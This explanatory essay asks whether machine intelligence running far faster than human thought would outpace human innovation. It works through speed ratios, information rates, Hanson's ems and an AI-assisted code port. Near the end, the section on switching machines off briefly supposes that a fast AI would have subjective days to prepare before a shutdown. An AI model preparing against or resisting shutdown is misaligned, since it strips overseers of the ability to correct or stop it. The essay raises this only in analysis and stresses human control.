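# Human-scale and machine-scale time: can faster technological intelligence outpace human innovation?

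## The question and the argument in outline

Human-scale time is the range of durations in which people perceive, think, act and live, from about a tenth of a second to a lifetime. Machine-scale time is the range in which electronic systems complete their steps, starting at around a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. Computer scientists, philosophers and futurists have long debated what would happen if thinking moved from human-scale to machine-scale time. Some conclude that a machine intelligence running at electronic speed would produce new technology so quickly that human inventors would fall hopelessly behind.

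An inventor who wants a better battery might expect to spend a year thinking about it by reading, calculating and sketching designs, most of which she will throw away. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a machine that did the same thinking equally well but a million times faster would need about 32 seconds. In a day it would do more than 2,700 years of thinking. But somebody or something would still have to build a cell, then charge and discharge it many hundreds of times, and a faster designer doesn't make the cell charge faster. How far the machine gets ahead of the inventor therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking.

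The half minute comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he wrote that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so people could design "mind-children" that think a million times faster than humans do. To such a being, half a minute might seem as long as a year does to a human, and an hour as long as a human lifetime (a million hours is 114 years). Minsky expected people to augment their own brains and eventually replace them entirely, so the fast thinkers would be humanity's heirs rather than its competitors. The argument about innovation uses his arithmetic but compares the fast thinkers with unaugmented human inventors.

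### The argument in five steps

1. Electronic parts run millions of times faster than neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. *Objection:* one tick of a chip's clock accomplishes far less than one firing of a neuron, so the two are not the same kind of step.

2. An artificial intelligence could think at something like that speed. *Objection:* a thought is made of a great many steps, and a machine may need so many of them that most of the advantage disappears.

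3. People would then be nearly still from its point of view, rooted in time much as plants are rooted in space. *Objection:* fast processing does not establish that the machine has a point of view, let alone one in which waiting for people feels long.

4. Such an intelligence would drive innovation, and each advance would hasten the next. *Objection:* good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and this may cancel whatever speed the machine gains.

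5. Technology-initiated innovation would therefore outpace human-initiated innovation. *Objection:* new technology also depends on experiments, on human wants and on people who check and adopt it, and these keep to human-scale time however fast the designer thinks.

The claim about electronic parts is the easiest of the five to support, but it establishes very little on its own. Minsky gets from parts to minds with the single word "hence". A system built of fast parts can still be slow at a given task, and the brain accomplishes a good deal with slow ones. He also wrote only that people *could* design such minds, not that they would.

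Subjective time here means the amount of thinking a mind does in a period, expressed as the time a human would need for it. A machine that thought a million times faster than a human would get through a subjective year in 32 seconds, whether or not it had any experience. People would therefore be almost motionless relative to its thinking. The conclusion about innovation doesn't depend on how people would look to the machine, because a machine with no inner life could still produce many patentable inventions.

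Faster thinking alone would not make progress keep accelerating. If a machine thought a million times faster than a human inventor but never improved, the pace of thinking would jump once and then hold steady. For each advance to speed up the next, the machine would have to help produce better machines, which could then produce better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

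A million machines that each think at the inventor's pace would also do a million years of thinking in a year. The conclusion could therefore hold even if no machine ever thinks much faster than a person.

### Human-initiated and technology-initiated innovation

The distinction goes back to 2005, when John Smart, an American futurist who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, responded to the physicist Jonathan Huebner. Huebner had argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation per person had been falling for over a century. Smart suggested that perhaps only "human-initiated innovation" was levelling off, while machines were taking over more of the work. The quoted phrase appears in a summary of his review that stbalbach (2005) posted as *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* on the discussion site MetaFilter.

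More precisely, human-initiated innovation is new technology whose problem and central idea both come from people. If either comes from a machine process, the innovation is technology-initiated. This definition is lopsided because one contribution from the machine is enough. If an inventor asks her machine for a better battery and the machine finds the chemistry, the battery counts as technology-initiated, even though she chose the problem. Counting innovations this way will favour machines well before they choose any problems themselves.

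### Speed and amount of work

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them, and fires an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond when the combined signal is strong enough. A computer chip keeps its circuits in step with a regular electrical beat, called its clock. At a clock frequency of three gigahertz, the clock beats three billion times a second, or once every third of a nanosecond.

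A speed ratio is how many times faster one system completes a given kind of step than another, and it has no meaning unless the step is specified. Dividing the millisecond by the third of a nanosecond gives a ratio of three million. A person who takes five seconds to add two ten-digit numbers is about fifteen billion times slower than a chip that adds them in one clock cycle. Recognising a friend's face takes a person well under a second, so a computer has much less to gain there. These are all valid comparisons between brains and electronics, but none of them is the single ratio between human and machine thought.

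Part of the reason is how the work is arranged. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before it, and parallel when the steps can be done at the same time. Ten people can dig a ditch at once, but only one fits at the bottom of a well. The brain makes up for its slow parts by working in parallel, with many of its tens of billions of neurons active at any moment. But a long proof is mostly serial, and so is a design in which every choice depends on the last.

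Engineers make a related distinction between latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, and throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given period. If a thousand inventors each need a year to develop a battery, their latency is one year and their throughput is a thousand batteries a year. Hiring another thousand inventors doubles the throughput, but each battery still takes a year.

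The fast machine and the million ordinary-speed machines do the same total amount of thinking in a given time, but they can take different amounts of time to solve the same problem. If the battery problem requires sifting a million candidate materials, each needing a separate year of study, both finish in a year. If it requires a single chain of reasoning that takes a person a year, the fast machine finishes in half a minute, while the million slower machines still need the year. Real invention involves both kinds of work in proportions that vary by field, so a speed ratio for thinking does not translate into a speed ratio for inventing.

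### Invention, innovation and two kinds of growth

Invention is the creation of a new device, material or process, and innovation is its practical use in new or better goods, services or ways of working. A battery chemistry that works in the laboratory is an invention. It becomes an innovation when manufacturers build it into cars and people drive them. A machine might make invention much faster but barely shorten the time from invention to practical use.

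Huebner defined invention and innovation more narrowly so that he could count them. His rate of invention is the number of US patents issued to US residents each year, divided by the US population. His rate of innovation is the number of important technological developments in the world each year, divided by the world's population. Because both rates are per person, they can fall even while the yearly totals rise, if the population grows faster than the totals.

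The claim that each advance hastens the next also covers two different patterns of growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows by the same proportion in equal periods of time, so its growth rate is kx, where k is a constant. Something that doubles every two years is 1,024 times larger after twenty years, and its value remains finite at every later date.

Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before: two years for the first, one year for the next, then six months, then three. The durations add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the four years are over. A quantity grows like this when its growth rate is proportional to its own square, kx². Starting from 1, with k equal to a quarter per year, the solution is

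x = 1 / (1 − t/4),

where t is the time in years. It gives 2 at year two, 4 at year three and 8 at year three and a half, and it has no finite value at year four. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No physical quantity can follow the curve all the way there, so the date marks where the model must fail, and what would happen in its place is something the formula cannot supply.

Early on, the two patterns are hard to tell apart. The exponential and runaway quantities are both 2 after two years, and about 2.8 and 4 a year later. A rough index of technological progress could easily hide that difference. Evidence that progress has been speeding up is therefore weak evidence for runaway growth. It also fits an S-shaped curve, which speeds up at first and then flattens as it nears a limit.

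### Three meanings of "outpaced"

Machines might outpace people in volume, meaning that over a given period more new technology is technology-initiated than human-initiated. Human inventors' share could shrink even if they did as well as before or better. Settling the matter requires counting innovations, which is difficult because it means deciding what to include and whether the person or the machine supplied the central idea.

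Machines might also innovate faster than people can follow, so that new technology arrives before people have understood the previous technology, checked it or decided what to do about it. The comparison here is with everyone who has to live with the results, including engineers, regulators and customers, not just inventors. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised a similar idea as the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which technological change is too fast for people to predict or control.

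People might also be outpaced in initiative, meaning that they stop initiating innovation at all. Smart came close to this view when he told the science journalist Robert Adler, in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), that people were heading for a comfortable cocoon in which "the machines are doing the work and the innovating". He was more guarded in The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006). There he urged readers to acknowledge "the slowness of human biology compared to our technological progeny", but he called people catalysts of technological change who do not fully control it, and he still wanted them to guide it. Because the definition above is lopsided, people should count as outpaced in this sense only when they no longer supply either the problems or the central ideas. If people still chose every problem and machines supplied every idea, human-initiated innovation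 would be zero by definition, but people would not have lost the initiative.

Any of the three can happen without the others. A machine that proposes a thousand new alloys a day may outproduce every metallurgist while each recipe remains simple enough for a student to read. A single system that redesigns itself every hour may be impossible for anyone to understand, yet account for a tiny share of the world's new technology. Even without fast machines, people might stop inventing because they already have most of what they want. The summary that stbalbach posted includes a version of this idea, in which, as technology satisfies more human needs, people lose interest in developing it and turn to personal growth.

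The five-step argument does not support claims about comprehension, volume and initiative equally well. Speed bears most directly on comprehension, which depends on how long machines take to produce something compared with how long people take to absorb it. Volume may depend more on how many machines there are and what they cost to run than on how quickly each one thinks. The speed ratio has very little bearing on initiative, since a slow person can set a problem for a fast machine. Whether people go on doing so depends on what they want and how much they choose to hand over.

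## How much faster electronic systems run than human thought

The claim that electronics is millions of times faster than the brain comes from comparing switching speeds and signalling speeds. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the clock of an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. A pulse travels along a nerve fibre at up to about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used all four figures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

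The switching ratio depends heavily on the firing rate used for neurons. A neuron has to reset after each pulse, which limits how often it can fire. At 200 pulses a second, each cycle takes five milliseconds, but most neurons rarely fire that fast. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the average for a neuron in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few pulses a second. Using four pulses a second instead of 200 raises the ratio from ten million to 500 million. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, assumes 10 to 100 cycles a second for the brain and two to three billion for the chip. He concludes that the chip runs hundreds of millions of times faster "to do a lot less", although his figures give a range of 20 million to 300 million.

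Estimates of the signalling ratio vary less. Végh and Berki (2022), in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer*, give 10 to 100 metres a second for nerves and about 100 million for electronics, a ratio of between one and ten million. Bostrom's ratio of 2.5 million uses the speed of light, but signals in wires and glass fibres travel more slowly. At two-thirds of the speed of light, which is more typical, his ratio drops to about 1.7 million. "Millions of times faster" is therefore a fair description of the components, as long as the exact number doesn't matter.

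Fast signals also allow a thinking machine to be much bigger. Bostrom asked how large a system could be if a signal had to make a round trip between any two points within ten milliseconds. In five milliseconds each way, a nerve pulse covers 60 centimetres and light covers 1,500 kilometres.

### Why fast parts don't make an equally fast mind

The speed ratio between circuits and neurons would carry over to a whole mind in one design, an electronic copy of a brain in which every neuron has its own circuit. Each circuit would do in one clock tick everything that the neuron does in one five-millisecond cycle, and signals between circuits would always arrive in time for the next tick. Such a copy would think millions of times faster than the original. Nobody has built one, and today's artificial intelligence works quite differently.

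The first problem with Bostrom's ratio is that a processor does very little in each tick. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, so a typical neuron combines signals from about a thousand others. If a single processor imitated the brain by updating one connection per tick, at two billion ticks a second, one pass through the whole brain would take 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours. The brain completes a cycle in five milliseconds, so the processor would be ten million times slower. This calculation is crude, because most neurons are quiet most of the time and a good program would skip them. But it uses the same clock speed and firing rate as Bostrom's ratio, and it gives the opposite result because the brain works in parallel.

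Bostrom pointed out that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row, which is why electronics has much less of a speed advantage over the brain in recognising a face than in arithmetic.

Moving data also takes time. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one tick of a two-gigahertz clock, which is less than the width of most computers. Végh and Berki argue that a realistic account of computing must include the time data spends in transit, because an operation can't begin until its inputs arrive and its result can't leave until it finishes. In the first electronic computers this delay hardly mattered, because each operation took around a millisecond and signals arrived almost at once. Engineers have since cut the time for an operation to less than a nanosecond, but signals travel no faster and the machines are still dozens of centimetres across.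 As a result, Végh and Berki write, moving data now takes longer than computing with it.

Adding processors helps only up to a point, because sharing out the work and collecting the results takes time. Végh and Berki cite tests of a bioinformatics program that ran up to 30 times faster on many processors than on one. It ran fastest with about 90 processors, and adding more slowed it down. Végh and Berki also listed artificial intelligence among the fields that these delays had stalled, a judgement that now looks wrong. Chip designers have found many ways to work around the delays but haven't eliminated them.

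A language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token by calculating with its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and, for every token, uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 200 billion operations per token, which would take 100 seconds on a processor that does one operation per tick at 2 billion ticks per second.

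Real chips do many thousands of these operations at once, so the arithmetic need not be the bottleneck, but the chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory for each token. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers five terabytes a second, fetching them takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can't produce more than 50 tokens a second for one user. A two-gigahertz clock ticks 40 million times in those 20 milliseconds. Engineers can shorten the time by spreading the parameters over several chips or by designing models that use only some of them for each token. Even so, a machine whose parts switch ten million times faster than neurons may need tens of millions of ticks to produce one token.

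### Ten bits a second

A tick is a poor unit for comparing minds, so it makes more sense to start from what people get done. Zheng and Meister measured this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of about a million equally likely ones takes 20 bits, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

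A typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute strikes ten keys a second, assuming five letters to a word. English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about one bit on average. The typist's output is therefore about 10 bits a second. Someone narrating at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13 bits a second.

The speed at which people can move their fingers or speak might explain these numbers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it straight away. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players study the cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order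 of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

The senses gather far more than this. The six million cone cells in an eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million, so the eye discards most of the signal before it reaches the brain. The cones' total capacity is 160 million times the 10 bits a second that a person uses. Zheng and Meister call this gap a paradox and conservatively put it at a factor of a million.

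That factor of a million compares a person's senses with the same person's behaviour, so it is different from the millions in the argument about machines. A video camera also records far more than its owner ever uses. The 10 bits a second is the relevant figure for comparing people with machines.

Other measurements are similar. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces this method to the psychologist William Hick, who found in 1952 that people's reaction times rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, as would be expected if people process information at a constant rate.

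Many people find the figure of 10 bits a second hard to believe, because a glance at a street seems to take in thousands of details at once. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but they feel that the rest is sharp because they can look there whenever they like. Anyone with a photographic memory should win every memory contest, yet the actual winners stay close to 10 bits a second.

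Zheng and Meister have a weaker answer to the suggestion that the brain unconsciously takes in much more than 10 bits a second. They conclude that nobody can test this directly, because an experimenter can find out what someone has absorbed only from that person's later behavior, which is limited to about 10 bits a second. But if so, their figure is a limit on what people can show, and the brain may be processing a good deal more.

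Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, points out that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. When a skilled player turns one face of a Rubik's cube, it includes the choice of face but not positioning the fingers, steadying the grip or correcting by touch, although these keep much of the nervous system busy. All the estimates also come from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks. Jiang considers it an open question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs underneath.

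*Information Theory and Cognition*, a 2018 review, describes a more general problem, which is that information theory deals with the range of messages someone might have sent, while people who study the mind usually care about the particular message. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes before picking one of 32 legal moves has produced at most five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second. A beginner who moves at random after one second has a rate hundreds of times higher. The estimate of 10 bits a second is good evidence about how fast people make observable choices, but it doesn't measure how fast they think.

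### Words per minute

Language models and people both produce words, so their speeds are directly comparable. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Speeds vary a lot between models and providers, so this comparison uses a round figure of 100 tokens a second for a large model answering one user. That equals 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute, which is about 28 times as fast as the narrator's 160 words a minute, 38 times as fast as the typist and 19 times as fast as someone reading silently at 240. Chips built to run language models can exceed 1,000 tokens a second, which raises all three ratios more than tenfold.

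The ratios are in the tens or hundreds. To talk a million times faster than a person, a model would have to produce about 3.6 million tokens a second in a single stream. A model that produces 100 tokens a second would have to double its speed about fifteen times to reach that rate.

By the measure used for typists, with five letters to a word and one bit to a letter, 75 words a second is 375 bits a second. Zheng and Meister imagine a future in which driverless cars process information at "kilobits/s", but a thousand bits a second would be only a hundred times the human rate of 10 bits a second.

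Many models also write out their working before they answer. At 100 tokens per second, a model that produces 10,000 tokens of working before a 300-word reply keeps the user waiting 100 seconds for the reply to begin. A person could speak 300 words in under two minutes, though the answer might not be as good. While words per minute is a fair measure of speech, it is doubtful as a measure of thought, because nobody knows how many words of a model's working correspond to a minute of human thinking.

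Language models read much faster than they write. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), notes that they can take in several books in seconds. Three 80,000-word novels in ten seconds, for example, would be 24,000 words a second, about 6,000 times the speed of a human reader. A model can process thousands of tokens in parallel when it reads because the whole text is available from the start. When it writes, it must choose each token before it can start the next.

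Providers can also run many copies of a model at once. A chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for many users' answers, so serving a hundred people need not take a hundred times as long as serving one. This raises throughput, the total output per second, but doesn't reduce latency, the time each user waits for an answer. A hundred copies each writing 100 tokens a second produce as many words as 2,800 people talking.

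### A whole task

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he used machines to translate Bun, a program he created that software developers use to run and package JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The original had 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days in May, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the machines were about 33 times faster in elapsed time.

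Sumner used a prerelease version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once, in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote or repaired code, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth corrected them. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three files, and then spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

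At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that pace, they could have written the million or so lines of the final change in 13 hours, or 5% of the time the job took. But none of the code worked at first. By Sumner's count, the compiler found about 16,000 errors once the code was written. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing took about two days and fixing these errors took 12 hours, though it counts only 1,600 of them.

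Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The Linux version passed every test a day and a half later, but the Windows version took longer. During this time, the copies undid one another's work, a slow search froze the disk for minutes at a time, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed. A model that wrote twice as fast would have saved little of that time.

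The project went so quickly because many copies ran around the clock, and the number of copies matters more than the speed of each one. If three engineers each work 1,800 hours a year, the job would take them 5,400 hours in total. Sixty-four copies running continuously for 11 days put in nearly 17,000. By this reckoning, each copy did about as much in an hour as an engineer does in 20 minutes. If fewer copies were running on average, each did more, but the average would have to fall to about 20 before a copy matched an engineer hour for hour.

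Sumner reports 690 million output tokens over the 11 days, an average of 726 a second. If code is counted as though it were English, that is about as much as 200 people talking at once. Each of the 64 copies averaged 11 tokens a second, including time spent waiting, which is about three times the pace of one person talking.

The factor of 33 may be unreliable, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and because the year of human work is his estimate for a project that he says his team would never have attempted. If his estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 17 to 66. The result itself is easier to check. The developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on many computers. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation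 introduced, all since fixed.

The job also suited machines unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and the copies could check their work at any hour against an existing set of tests with more than a million checks. An inventor looking for a better battery has no such specification or tests. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Genewein and colleagues list the port among achievements that are possible today only at steep cost, though they expect the cost to fall quickly.

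### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests artificial intelligence, publishes a widely quoted "time horizon" for each leading model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how fast the model works, although it sounds as if it does. To calculate it, METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time or estimate how long skilled people take on each. They then have the model attempt the same tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

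A model with a time horizon of four hours can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Its time horizon would be the same whether it finished such a task in ten minutes or two days. A model whose horizon doubles can do longer tasks, but it may also have become slower. To convert a time horizon into a speed ratio, one would also need to know how long the model took.

### Ratios by kind of step

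The ratios get smaller as the step gets closer to a finished piece of work. The last row, which describes 64 copies working together on a translation, is the most relevant to the argument that machines will out-innovate people. The question of how a ratio of millions would feel to a machine concerns machines that don't exist yet.

| Kind of step | Human | Electronic | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
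| Switching | 200 pulses a second, at peak | 2 billion clock ticks a second | 10 million |
| Signalling | up to 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) | 2.5 million |
| Reading | 240 words a minute | three novels in ten seconds | about 6,000 |
| Word output, one stream | 160 words a minute, spoken | 4,500 words a minute (100 tokens a second) | 28 |
| Word output, one stream on specialised chips | 160 words a minute, spoken | 45,000 words a minute (1,000 tokens a second) | 280 |
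| Word output, all copies in the Bun port | 160 words a minute, spoken | about 33,000 words a minute (726 tokens a second) | about 200 |
| Whole task, the Bun port | about a year for three engineers, as Sumner estimates | 11 days for about 64 copies | about 33 |

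## How people would appear to a much faster mind

The third step of the argument compares how people would appear to a much faster mind with how trees appear to people. A person can walk across a hundred-metre field in about 70 seconds, while an oak in the field stays rooted in space. A mind that thought a million times faster than the walker would do as much thinking during that walk as she does in more than two years, so to that mind she would seem rooted in time.

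Plants are slow as well as fixed in place, so comparing people to them is more apt than it first seems. In *Xenopsychology*, an essay on what alien minds might be like, Freitas (1984) points out that time-lapse photography shows vines in tropical forests struggling viciously with each other. A Venus flytrap can register two touches and snap shut within seconds, but most plants take hours to respond to anything. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. If a plant takes two hours to respond to the same light, the person is 28,800 times faster. A mind faster than people by the same factor would find them about as slow to react as people find plants.

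To a mind running a million times faster than ours, people would seem to move more slowly than some plants seem to us to grow. A person walking would cover 12 centimetres in one of that mind's subjective days, while the fastest bamboos grow several times that far in an ordinary day.

### Outside time and subjective time

Subjective time equals outside time multiplied by the speed ratio. The three ratios here are hypothetical, because no real machine has a single ratio for all its thinking.

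| Outside the mind | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter-second reaction | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| One second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| A five-second sentence | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| One hour | 4.2 days | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| One day | 100 days | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| Outside time needed for one subjective year | 3.65 days | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |

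A mind would have to run more than a million times faster than a human one to live through years while somebody finishes a sentence, as people sometimes imagine. At ten million times faster, which is the ratio of a chip's clock rate to a neuron's maximum firing rate, a five-second sentence would seem to last 19 months.

### Faster or smarter

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. He suggested that at 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A thesis that takes a person four years would take it about three and a half hours. He also imagined such a mind watching somebody drop a teacup. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 subjective minutes at that speed. Bostrom expected that such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects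 because the physical world would seem so slow.

The definition covers only speed. In discussing whether artificial minds would be smarter than people or just faster, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* observes that a pack of dogs would never come up with the theory of relativity, however long they tried. The computer scientist Hutter (2012) likewise notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

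A machine could also match a human mind in ability but think more slowly. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge mentions the far-fetched possibility of building such a machine on weaker hardware by giving up speed. If it ran a hundred times slower than a person, it would appear to people much as a plant does.

The example of the dogs is a good argument against expecting speed to make up for a lack of ability, but a poor one against Bostrom's speed superintelligence. People came up with relativity, and a mind that can do everything people can do, only faster, would get there sooner. Whether it could also have ideas that no person would ever reach is a separate question.

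### Hanson's fast emulations

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of fast minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is an emulation of a particular person's brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Because an em would go through the same steps of thought as the original person, subjective time has a clearer meaning for ems than for other kinds of machine.

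Hanson guessed that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. It would experience a subjective year in just under nine hours, and if a person took ten minutes to answer a question, it would wait a subjective week. He expected the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. One em running a million times faster than a human would then cost about as much as a thousand typical ems and do the same total amount of thinking, so an employer would pay for the single fast one mainly when the work had to be done in sequence.

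In Hanson's scenario, ems would run at many different speeds. Managers would tend to run faster than the people under them, and ems could change speed to hold a meeting. Hanson gave faster ems that worked in the physical world smaller robot bodies, because short limbs can move back and forth faster than long ones. If height shrinks in proportion to speed, a typical em's body would be less than two millimetres tall.

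These are informed guesses about a technology that doesn't exist. But they are a useful corrective to the idea that people would seem like plants to a faster mind, because the ems they describe routinely deal with much slower ones. A manager who runs ten times faster than her staff has to plan around the wait for their replies, but she still needs their work.

### More time to think, less to think about

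According to Hutter, what a mind would gain from running faster depends on what else speeds up with it. He imagined people living in a simulated world inside a computer. If the computer became faster and everything in the simulation sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts would keep pace with their surroundings. They would notice the change only if they could see the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. The people outside would appear slower "but not dumber". In a speed explosion, where faster machines keep designing still faster ones, the outside world would seem to slow almost to a halt.

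An inventor in that simulated world would produce no more inventions per subjective year than before, but an outside observer would see the inventions arrive faster and the inventor's simulated experiments finish faster.

If only the mind speeds up, Hutter points out, the effect is equivalent to slowing down its environment. The mind has more time to think about each observation but observes less per subjective hour. If information arrives at b bits a second and the speed ratio is r, the mind receives b/r bits per subjective second. At a ratio of a million, a video stream of five million bits a second slows to five bits per subjective second, about the rate at which a memory champion learns binary digits. A person typing at 10 bits a second would supply one bit every 28 subjective hours.

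Extra thinking helps while there is still something to work out. A chess player can see the whole board, so more time lets her look further ahead without any new information. But finding out whether a coin is biased requires data. After 100 tosses, an estimate of the chance of heads has a standard error (a measure of its typical error) of about five percentage points, and a century of thinking about those tosses won't reduce it. Halving it takes another 300 tosses. At one toss every three seconds, they would take 15 minutes, or 28 subjective years for a mind running a million times faster than a human's.

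Hutter thought it fairly clear that a mind with limited computing power can use only so much information, but "much less clear" that there is a limit to what more thinking can extract from limited information. The coin is an extreme case because its tosses contain no hidden pattern, but a scientist might find something in old measurements that everyone else had missed.

He also considered the reverse, using the example of colleagues who respond very slowly. From one's own point of view, speeding them up is the same as slowing oneself down. More information arrives for each step of thought, so decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned.

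Information is scarce for the fast mind only relative to its own speed of thought. In an ordinary hour, it receives as much information as a slower mind would and has more time to think about it. Faster thinking is therefore an advantage for the pace of innovation as people measure it, in ordinary years, even when its returns diminish.

### Waiting for signals, motors and people

The fast mind would also have to wait for its own signals. Light needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres along the surface to the far side of the Earth. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, that is 18.5 subjective hours. In glass fibre, where light is slower, the message would take nearly 28 subjective hours, and an answer would take as long again. Bostrom compared this to air travel. Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet, so sending a message to the far side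 of the Earth would take the fast mind about as much subjective time as flying there takes a person.

Fast minds that wanted to talk to each other would therefore be better off running in the same building. A signal could travel between two computers 100 metres apart in half a microsecond, or half a subjective second. Hanson likewise expected ems to crowd into dense cities.

The same delay limits the size of a single mind. Bostrom's limit is 1,500 kilometres for a round trip of ten milliseconds. If the trip must still take ten subjective milliseconds, the limit falls to 15 kilometres for a mind running 100 times faster, 150 metres at 10,000 times and 1.5 metres at a million times. A mind that spreads across a large data centre to gain more processors may have to give up some speed, unless its distant parts can work without exchanging data often.

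Machines with moving parts are usually slower still. At a ratio of a million, a robot arm that takes one second to pick up a screw would take 11.6 subjective days. A part delivered the next day would arrive after about 2,700 subjective years, and a reply to an email an hour later would arrive after about 114. Very small devices are faster, because a tiny mirror or valve can move thousands of times a second, but they can't lift heavy loads.

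In a 2003 talk at Stanford, John Smart described programs that try out millions of designs and keep the best. He said this method worked at ten million times human speed, according to Chou's notes on the talk, *Understanding the Singularity* (2003). His example was a winged body on a pole with electronic muscles, which was flying after three hours. At ten million times human speed, three hours would equal 3,400 years of human effort. But if each trial required the wings to flap for one second, there was time for only 10,800 trials. The factor of ten million makes sense as a rate of generating designs on a computer, but we can infer little from it about how fast anyone could test them on real wings.

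### Where the comparison with plants fails

People make the machines, supply them with electricity and can switch them off, and no plant does anything like this to an animal. Pressing the switch might take a second. With warning, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would have 11.6 subjective days to prepare in that second, but it would still need the electricity. People can also bargain with a machine, set it problems or refuse to build what it designs.

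Animals also depend on plants for food, however much faster they move. A hungry cow can't make the grass grow sooner.

Freitas thought that sufficiently different minds could not communicate. He measured the difference by the Sentience Quotient, the base-10 logarithm of the number of bits a brain can process per second for each kilogram of its mass. He put people at about 13 and most plants at about −2. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) had already used trees and humans to illustrate a meeting between species ten points apart. In the later essay, he wrote that messages across a gap of ten points or more could not be very meaningful. He thought the nearest people come to communicating with plants is planting, watering and fertilising them.

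By this measure, a human mind that ran a million times faster without gaining any weight would rise by only six points, to 19. That is less than half the gap between people and plants. But the quotient is a poor guide to which minds can talk to each other, because Freitas's figures also put honeybees within several points of people, and people can't converse with honeybees. An em could talk to a person at any speed ratio, since it would know the person's language and could space out its words.

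Hutter similarly suggested that fast minds could address people in slow motion, at the highest rate people could take in, but he did not expect this to last. People could record the fast society and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. He also expected the fast minds to compress their information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. These are good reasons to doubt that people could follow everything the fast minds did, but they don't rule out conversation with a machine that has a reason to make itself understood.

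The comparison also assumes that the fast mind experiences the wait. A high-speed camera can take a million pictures a second. Played back at 25 pictures a second, one second of its footage lasts 11 hours, and the people in it barely move. Yet no one supposes that the camera experiences that second as a long wait.

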